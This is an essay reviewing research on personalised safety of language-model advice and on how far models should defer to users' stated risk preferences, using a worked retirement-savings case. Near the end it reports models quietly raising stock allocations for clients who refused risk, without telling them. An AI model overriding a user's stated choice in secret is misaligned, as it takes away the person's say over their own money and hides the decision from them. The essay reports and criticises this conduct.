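People who had worked in health care or financial advice then invented profiles of users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems that made each other worse. Each profile had 14 items, including age, debts, health and social network.

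OpenAI's o3 scored the safety of every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), both for a generic user and for each particular user. The scores were based on how likely and severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate warnings. The ranges below cover the three models.

| What the judge knew about the user | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6–5.0 | 5.0–5.1 |
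| Low vulnerability | 5.4–5.8 | 5.1–5.4 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.4–4.9 | 4.0–4.5 |
| High vulnerability | 2.9–3.2 | 2.8–3.0 |

The answers were the same in every row, and only the judge's information changed. In one case, a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia asked how to lose weight without a gym. The model recommended that she weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist, and it mentioned eating disorders only in a warning at the end.

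Another user, a delivery driver with two children, asked what to do with a small inheritance. He had an income of $18,000, no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt. The model suggested putting the money in a savings account while he decided. Kempermann and colleagues count this as harmful because his card charges over 20% interest and the account pays about 4%. On $3,500, the difference is at least $560 a year. However, the model suggested paying off expensive debts as the next step, so he would lose that much only if he stopped at the first step.

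### Adding the facts that users would disclose

Real users often include some facts about themselves, so in the second experiment the researchers added such facts to the questions. For each theme, 100 regular users of language models ranked the 14 profile items by how likely they would be to mention them, and ten professionals ranked the same items by relevance to safe advice. The researchers then collected new answers to questions that included the top one, three or five items from each ranking.

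For highly vulnerable users, the five most relevant facts reduced the gap between the two safety scores from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from about 2.1–2.2 to 1.3–1.4 in health. The facts users said they would disclose worked about as well, which is unsurprising because the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 items in health and 3.75 in finance. For diet questions, the two lists contained the same five items.

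Participants ranked items from a list, so their rankings don't show whether they would have thought to mention those items themselves. The prompts were also unusually candid, since a prompt that included the user's health gave everything the profile said about it. The 17-year-old would have mentioned both anorexia and therapy, which a real teenager who wants to lose weight might well keep quiet about.

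Even when a prompt includes a user's income, debts, savings, family and health, the model lacks information about whether they have friends who could help or whether they can follow technical language.

### How much of the gap comes from the judge

The study's main weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against human ratings. Their instructions also let the judge subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources, so up to half of the two-point drop could come from the scoring rule.

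This matters even more in the second experiment, because the judge could still deduct that point no matter how well the model used the added facts. In finance, the remaining gap for highly vulnerable users was about as large as the gap for low-vulnerability users, whose scores went up when the judge saw their profiles. The one-point adjustments alone could produce roughly this pattern, so the evidence that disclosure can't close the gap is weaker than the evidence that vulnerable users get less suitable answers.

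### Facts that users mentioned in other chats

Real conversations show a similar problem. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) adapted the same scoring method to ChatGPT histories donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For each of 5,657 health conversations, they built a profile from what the user had revealed in earlier chats. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the conversation with and without the profile.

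Without the profile, 26% to 38% of the conversations, depending on the country, scored 3 or less out of 7, which counted as high-risk. With the profile, 43% to 52% did. Adding it changed about a quarter of the low-risk conversations to high-risk, but only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones to low-risk.

Conversations about fitness and lifestyle changed most, and their high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. Advice on fasting or lifting weights suits many healthy adults but can harm someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. A one-point deduction for vulnerable users couldn't explain all of these changes, since 12% to 15% of conversations lost at least three points.

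In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already disclosed the crucial fact, earlier in the conversation or in a previous one. People may see no need to repeat an old diagnosis when they ask about exercise. The study doesn't establish that ChatGPT had access to the earlier chats when it answered, but a product with memory could use them to add a warning.

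The participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers measured risk scores, not actual harm. One researcher read 128 conversations that the judge had flagged without using the profile and found a specific fault in each. Nobody checked the scores that used the profile in the same way.

### How much extra context raises safety scores

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the PENGUIN benchmark to measure how much personal context helps in such cases. It has 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic, with up to ten facts about each user, such as age, job, mental health and current emotion.

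Six models answered each question with and without these facts. GPT-4o, which always saw the whole profile, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average score rose 43%, from 2.79 without the facts to 4.00 with them.

This judge has better support than the one in Kempermann and colleagues' study, because its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.92 on 350 cases. But the PENGUIN score averages sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's circumstances, so part of the rise may reflect kinder or more tailored answers rather than safer ones.

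Some facts helped much more than others. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 scenarios and gave the models one fact at a time:

| Fact in the prompt | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Gender | 3.33 |
| Age | 3.43 |
| Physical health | 3.50 |
| History of self-harm | 3.83 |
| Current emotion | 3.90 |
| Mental health | 3.97 |

Many people would hesitate to type the three most useful facts about themselves. When the researchers allowed only three facts per user, choosing the best three for each person worked better than using these same three for everyone.

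Few people provide as much context as the full PENGUIN profiles contain. When Wu and colleagues searched Reddit forums on topics such as relationships and mental health, only 0.4% of posts passed their filter, which required at least seven of the ten facts. The 43% improvement is therefore what a model could gain when users are unusually forthcoming.

More context can also make an answer less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that a user's history can make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, a model might be more likely to answer a question about poisons if the user had often discussed writing crime novels.

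### Not knowing what to mention

People can leave out important details even when they have them in writing. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, some with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. According to a summary by Sayres and colleagues, the models identified conditions accurately when given the scenarios directly, but performance fell by more than half when people described the scenarios to them.

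In the 30 conversations the researchers read, participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, according to Nature Asia (2026). Without medical training, they presumably couldn't tell which details of a scenario mattered. The models sometimes gave misleading information too, so omissions explain only part of the fall.

People describing their own symptoms also have to remember them. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 7 of 15 participants were unsure of details such as when or how often a symptom occurred. Some remembered more after reading the AI's answer, including one who realised, "I should have mentioned it's worse at night".

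Newer models don't always make up for such omissions. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) describes a simulated medical conversation in which the user asked GPT-6 Sol to stay focused. The model complied but did not recover some of the missing medical history. This is a single case, but it shows how a reasonable request can keep a model from getting information it needs.

### Gaps that models don't notice

A model can ask for a missing fact only if it detects that something is missing. Litvak and Liu (2026) argue in *The Severance Problem* that models have no representation of what information about a user they are missing. If someone asks whether to take a job offer, a model might ask about the salary and the commute but never about the family, even though the user may have a partner who has just lost a job or a child who dreads changing schools.

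As a remedy, they tested adding a list of six areas of the user's life to the prompt (body, time, real-life consequences, past, roles and feelings), with each area filled in or marked as unknown. Five models answered 30 requests for advice from each of ten invented users, and GPT-5.2 judged the answers. The table gives the averages across the five models.

| What the prompt contained | Missing facts flagged | Answers with invented details | Answers with harmful advice | Usefulness (1–5) |
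|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2.0 | 0.3% | 14% | 3.2 |
| Facts about the user | 1.6 | 6.5% | 9% | 3.6 |
| List of unknowns | 4.5 | 0.1% | 5% | 3.1 |
| Facts and list | 3.3 | 2.7% | 5% | 3.4 |

Facts about the user made the answers more useful and less harmful, but the models flagged fewer gaps and invented more details. Some of this is expected, since each fact fills a gap and gives the model something to embellish. More surprisingly, the list of unknowns reduced harmful advice more than the facts did, although it contained nothing about the user.

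In one example, a 67-year-old in remission from prostate cancer asked for help with a letter refusing vaccines. When given only the facts, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the cancer but still wrote the letter. When also given the list, it did not write the letter and first asked what his oncologist thought.

Litvak and Liu also gave Claude the same facts either as bullet points or under the six headings. Even when every heading contained information, Claude flagged 1.8 more missing facts per answer with the headings than with the bullet points. No profile covers a whole life, so many of these gaps may be real, but a model that keeps pointing out gaps could become tiresome. The users were invented, and nobody has tested the list on real people over many conversations.

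### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Some people know what they prefer but can't state the rule behind it. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The experts later described their professional background, wrote down their scoring criteria and explained their reasoning on some examples.

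The researchers then tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores through model editing, which changes a limited part of a model's weights. Given only the expert's background, the edited model matched between 20% and 39% of the scores exactly. Adding the written criteria lowered the match rate for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. When the explanations were added as well, the match rate was still below the background-only result for seven experts.

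Most of the drops from adding the criteria were under 5 percentage points, so some may be due to chance. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, and may have described how they thought they ought to judge. A larger model that received the criteria in its prompt might use them better. The study is therefore only tentative evidence about ordinary self-descriptions, but it shows that an expert's sincere account of their standards can fail to help a model predict their judgments.

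Examples worked better. When Lin and colleagues put a few of an expert's past scores in the prompt, without editing the model, accuracy rose for all nine experts, from an average of 16% to 27%. This fits the earlier finding in *PACIFIC* that past preferences were more informative to a model than personality labels.

People can state a preference clearly and still leave out the reason for it. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who doesn't want to share their real-time location and asks how to keep their family updated. A model might suggest an app that automatically sends their location on arrival. This respects the user's words but still creates a record of where they have been. The researchers assume the user would object to this, but some people would be happy with the app, and the stated preference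 doesn't show which kind of person is asking.

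## How far a model should defer to what users say about themselves

Even a model that knew exactly how a user feels about risk would have to choose between investing as the user would and investing in whatever way is likely to serve the user best. Better measurement can't settle this choice, because people disagree about what the advice is for.

Ruth, an invented client, is 27, has a secure job and wants to save $3,600 a year until she retires at 67. On the four-level risk question, she chooses "Not willing to take any financial risks". Yet 80% of her workplace pension is in stocks, and she left it there when the market fell last year. When someone asks what the new savings are for, she says she never wants to depend on her daughter for money.

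### Stated, revealed and deep preferences

Besides stated and revealed preferences, Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a third target for calibration, deep preferences, which would best satisfy a person's deep values and commitments. Ruth's stated preference points to holding no stocks, and her revealed preference points to 80% in stocks. Her deep preference is for independence in old age, which probably requires some stocks, but no exact percentage follows from it.

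Ruth might be wrong about her stated preference, since people are sometimes mistaken about what they want. Her revealed preference is doubtful too, because her employer may have picked the pension fund and she may never have opened a statement. Some people also don't want an assistant to copy their behaviour. For example, someone who panics and sells in every crash might reasonably want an adviser that doesn't.

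Deep preferences are the hardest to discover, which is why Clatterbuck and colleagues set them aside, even though they sound like the right target. Where deep preferences differ from what a person says and does, developers would have to impose limits that the model can't learn from the user. In Ruth's case, the developers would then be deciding what her values require.

### An AI as proxy or tool

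Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two relationships between people and the AI agents that act for them. A proxy represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With off-the-shelf tools, the developer sets or tightly limits each tool's attitude to risk, and users choose among several tools. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss software that takes actions, such as buying shares or booking flights, but the question of whose attitude to risk to follow also arises, in a milder form, for a model that only gives advice.

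The case for a proxy is clearest when the AI speaks for someone. A lawyer or personal assistant is supposed to act as the client would, whereas a doctor or travel agent is mainly supposed to get a good result. If an AI assistant arranged Ruth's meetings far more boldly than she would, it would misrepresent her even if every meeting went well.

How far a model should defer to a user's caution also depends on why attitudes to risk matter. Suppose an adviser secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot and wins, leaving the client slightly richer. The client has lost nothing if caution is only a strategy for getting money, but has lost something despite the profit if they also care about not having their savings gambled. On that second view, only an assistant that is as cautious as the client can serve them well.

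Gârbacea makes a related argument from autonomy, that personalised models let people define their own preferences and values, whereas training on averaged preferences imposes the dominant group's norms on everyone. Averaging can't reconcile some differences, including attitudes to risk, without favouring someone's values. Gârbacea would still restrict deference by keeping the same safety limits for all users.

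The case for a tool starts from the idea that people may want a good result but choose a poor way to get it. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would decline one toss but accept a hundred. Each toss gains $125 on average (0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 750), and someone who takes a hundred has only about a 7% chance of losing money overall, which happens if 42 or fewer come up heads. A proxy that copied the person's reluctance at every toss would refuse all hundred.

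Long-term investing only partly resembles these tosses. The tosses are independent and the stakes stay the same, but an investor's savings grow, so a crash in the last few years can wipe out much more money than one at the start. Still, someone who judges each year's investment separately may end up with a result they would have rejected if they had considered all the years together.

People can also inspect a tool's track record before choosing it, whereas a proxy fitted to one person has no comparable record. American rules require workplace retirement plans to show their returns over one, five and ten years beside those of a suitable market index. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest similar figures for AI agents, such as how many flights a cautious travel assistant misses and how long its users wait at airports.

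As a model for such a menu, they reproduce three portfolios from Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014:

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Bonds | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Cash | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Growth of $10,000 | $389,519 | $676,126 | $892,028 |
| Largest loss | −14.0% | −32.3% | −44.4% |

Clients can choose their level of risk from the menu, but only within the range Schwab's experts consider reasonable. The menu has no option for someone like Ruth, who wants no stocks.

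### Limits on deference

A model that acts purely as a user's proxy is a problem when the user is reckless. If it faithfully copied an extreme gambler, it would put the person's savings into lottery tickets or a fashionable cryptocurrency. A human adviser can't stop a client from doing this, but can refuse to help.

Deference can also endanger other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its user hates being late. The car lowers the user's risk of lateness by risking everyone else's safety. This objection has less force for retirement savings, where most of the loss falls on the saver, although a bankrupt parent may well need a child's help.

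Developers also have duties. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case behind the modern law of negligence, the court held that people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to those their acts closely affect. Clatterbuck and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI agents. A developer who releases an agent without testing how it handles risk is negligent, and one who knows the dangers and does too little about them is reckless.

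Someone who thinks an AI should copy its user's attitude to risk can make an exception for unreasonable attitudes. Most of the disagreement is then about what counts as unreasonable. Developers could also start everyone from a moderate default and let users move it only part of the way toward their own attitude, or have the AI defer more on restaurant bookings than on pensions.

Models also need a default for users whose attitude to risk they don't know. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people deciding for someone else should then assume the most cautious attitude within reason. For example, a driver who finds the seat belts broken should fix them before collecting the passengers, even if it turns out that everyone would rather have left on time.

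Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that a cautious default works for financial decisions. It protects clients from losses but also deprives them of likely gains, and an investor can complain about either. In Schwab's figures, the conservative portfolio ended with less than half as much as the aggressive one. Treating the loss as worse than the missed gain already assumes a cautious attitude, so it can't justify one. The objection is a good one for a 27-year-old's pension but weaker for money that someone needs next year, because a loss could leave them unable to pay the rent and a missed gain wouldn't.

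Deference can also let developers avoid blame. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged only the test driver. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, and the car warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that approval is genuine only if people have the information and time to judge what they are approving. A financial app that records "client accepted high risk" after one tap on a slider would hardly meet that standard.

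Overall, they lean towards tools, partly because developers can limit reckless behaviour and partly because nobody can yet measure a person's attitude to risk well enough to build an accurate proxy.

### Self-reports as instructions

The simplest way to make a model defer to users is to put what they say about risk into the prompt. Clatterbuck and colleagues find more support for general self-reports than for most alternatives. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, Dohmen and colleagues found that asking people how willing they are to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general tendency. Self-reports also predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money.

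Choices between imaginary lotteries are less reliable, as the retests showed, and different versions of the task rank the same people differently by caution. People also avoid large real gambles more than they expect to, so a user who sounds bold about a hypothetical loss may be less bold when facing a real one.

A person's general attitude to risk only partly explains their attitude in a particular area of life. In the German survey, answers about different areas, such as driving, health and money, correlated at around 0.5, and a single underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation between people. Someone who arrives at the airport at the last minute may also keep all their savings in the bank. Bakshi and colleagues found only a weak link between households' risk ratings and their stock holdings, which is another reason for caution.

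Clatterbuck and colleagues raise two problems with prompting in particular. It works only if users know their own attitude to risk and can describe it, and models tend to apply instructions too broadly. If Ruth wrote "I avoid risk" in a standing profile with her savings in mind, a model might also advise her against changing jobs.

Their proposal is deliberately coarse. Users rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the developer sorts them into five classes, with the assistant behaving differently for each. For an international flight, the assistant gets people who answer 0 or 1 to the airport six hours early, those who answer 4 to 6 three hours early, and those who answer 9 or 10 one hour early. It then adjusts to each user's choices in one area, such as travel, without applying that adjustment to other areas.

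Coarse classes avoid false precision, but they don't make the answer more reliable. In the Basel-Berlin data, a third of people changed their financial rating by at least two points within six months. With these five classes, a two-point change moves the person into a different class unless it is between 4 and 6. A developer using the scheme would still need to ask about a changed answer before acting on it.

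### Willingness and capacity in suitability rules

Financial regulation has long had to deal with clients whose wishes and circumstances conflict. Since advice under ESMA's guidelines has to fit both a client's risk tolerance and their risk capacity, each works as a separate limit. In simplified form:

acceptable risk = the lower of what the client is willing to take and what the client can afford to lose

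The homebuyers need their down payment in twelve months, so their capacity for risk is lower than their willingness to take it, however relaxed they are about a crash. Ruth is less willing to take risk than she is able to. She could wait decades for a recovery, but being able to afford a loss doesn't mean she has agreed to risk one.

The rules therefore give more weight to a client's caution than to their boldness. Boldness can't justify a loss the client can't afford, while caution counts even if the client could afford more risk. This is close to Buchak's principle, and Clatterbuck and colleagues' objection about missed gains applies to both.

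The simplified test also leaves out a conflict between the client's objectives. Ruth wants to take no risk and to have enough money at 67. If she can't have both, the adviser has to tell her so, because the two limits don't determine which she should give up.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the October 2026 version, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. But the new Spec also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

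According to the same passage, the model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think longer, and raise these points when appropriate. For example, it can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. In effect, the model should follow the preference the user states after having a chance to reconsider. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people who are making a mistake and then letting them make it.

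The Spec also ranks what users say above what a model infers about them. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. The model also shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, it should state its assumption or ask. So the model can't use Ruth's pension as a reason to ignore her answer, but it can ask her about the difference.

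Deferring to users doesn't mean telling them what they want to hear. Users can ask for a particular perspective, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains, but the model should not assume they want one just because it would please them. If Ruth asks whether a savings account will be enough for retirement, the model should not give a more reassuring answer because she dislikes risk.

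Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of these rules are defaults, which users and the companies building on OpenAI's models can change. Developers direct an application within OpenAI's limits, and users direct it within the developer's. A brokerage could therefore restrict its assistant to three portfolios, and the same model that acts much like a proxy in ChatGPT would become a tool in the brokerage's app.

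OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. One of the Spec's principles, KIberblick reports, is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. Users still have good reason to wonder, because adding a profile roughly halved the share of useful options that models mentioned in the PRISK tests by Wang and colleagues.

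Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the Spec's principles and rules of action. A focus on character presumably leaves more to the model's judgement when a client's wishes conflict with their interests. Rules make the model's behaviour easier to predict, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases.

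### Forty years to invest and no appetite for risk

Ruth is one of those difficult cases. Suppose that a savings account earns 1% a year after inflation and stocks earn 5%, and that she needs $220,000 at 67 in addition to her pensions. If she saves $3,600 a year for 40 years, she will have paid in $144,000. At constant returns, her savings would grow to these amounts:

| Share in stocks | Average return after inflation | Savings at 67 |
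|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | $176,000 |
| 30% | 2.2% | $227,000 |
| 50% | 3.0% | $271,000 |
| 80% | 4.2% | $359,000 |

Returns vary, so any of the portfolios with stocks could end well below its figure. The savings account would be much steadier but would leave her about $44,000 short. If she refuses all risk to the account's value, she will almost certainly fall short, and her answer to the risk question doesn't show whether she knew that.

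A proxy would recommend no stocks if it followed her stated preference and 80% if it followed her behaviour. A tool with Schwab's menu would offer at least 30%, which happens to be enough on these assumptions. But it would do so without any information about why she refused risk, and she might sell everything after the first bad year. Selling in a crash could leave her with less than the savings account would have.

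A model could also quietly give Ruth some stocks anyway. Something like this happened when Bakshi and colleagues warned models that clients' answers about risk are unreliable, which raised the average stock share for clients who refused all risk from 4% to 22%. Ruth might be better off with 22%, but a model that discounted her answer without telling her would be making the kind of private decision the Spec warns against.

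It would be better for the model to show her the projections and ask which risk she wants to avoid. She may have meant that she can't bear to run out of money in old age, in which case holding some stocks would serve that preference. Or she may have meant that she doesn't want to see her balance fall, even for a year. In that case, the model can tell her that to reach $220,000 at 1%, she would have to save about $4,500 a year, $900 more than she planned.

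The way a model presents these figures can push Ruth towards an answer. Rahman, Cowan and Desai found that an argument tied to investors' own lives is more persuasive even when the recommendation is arbitrary. If the model mentions Ruth's daughter when it describes the shortfall, it should describe the losses just as vividly. Schwab's conservative portfolio fell by 14% at its worst, and Ruth should see that figure beside the $227,000.

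If she understands all this, can't save more and still wants no stocks, the proxy and tool views conflict. A developer who favours the tool view could refuse to offer a portfolio that will probably miss her goal. But the money is hers, she would bear most of the harm, and she has seen what her choice is likely to cost. So the model should help her find the best savings account and inflation-linked bonds, and ask again in a few years. At 27, she would still have time to change her mind.

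The same reasoning doesn't apply to a client who wants to put next year's rent into a single cryptocurrency. That client may be just as sincere and well informed as Ruth, but can't afford the loss. An adviser bound by suitability rules couldn't recommend it, and a model that manages the client's money should decline to place the order.
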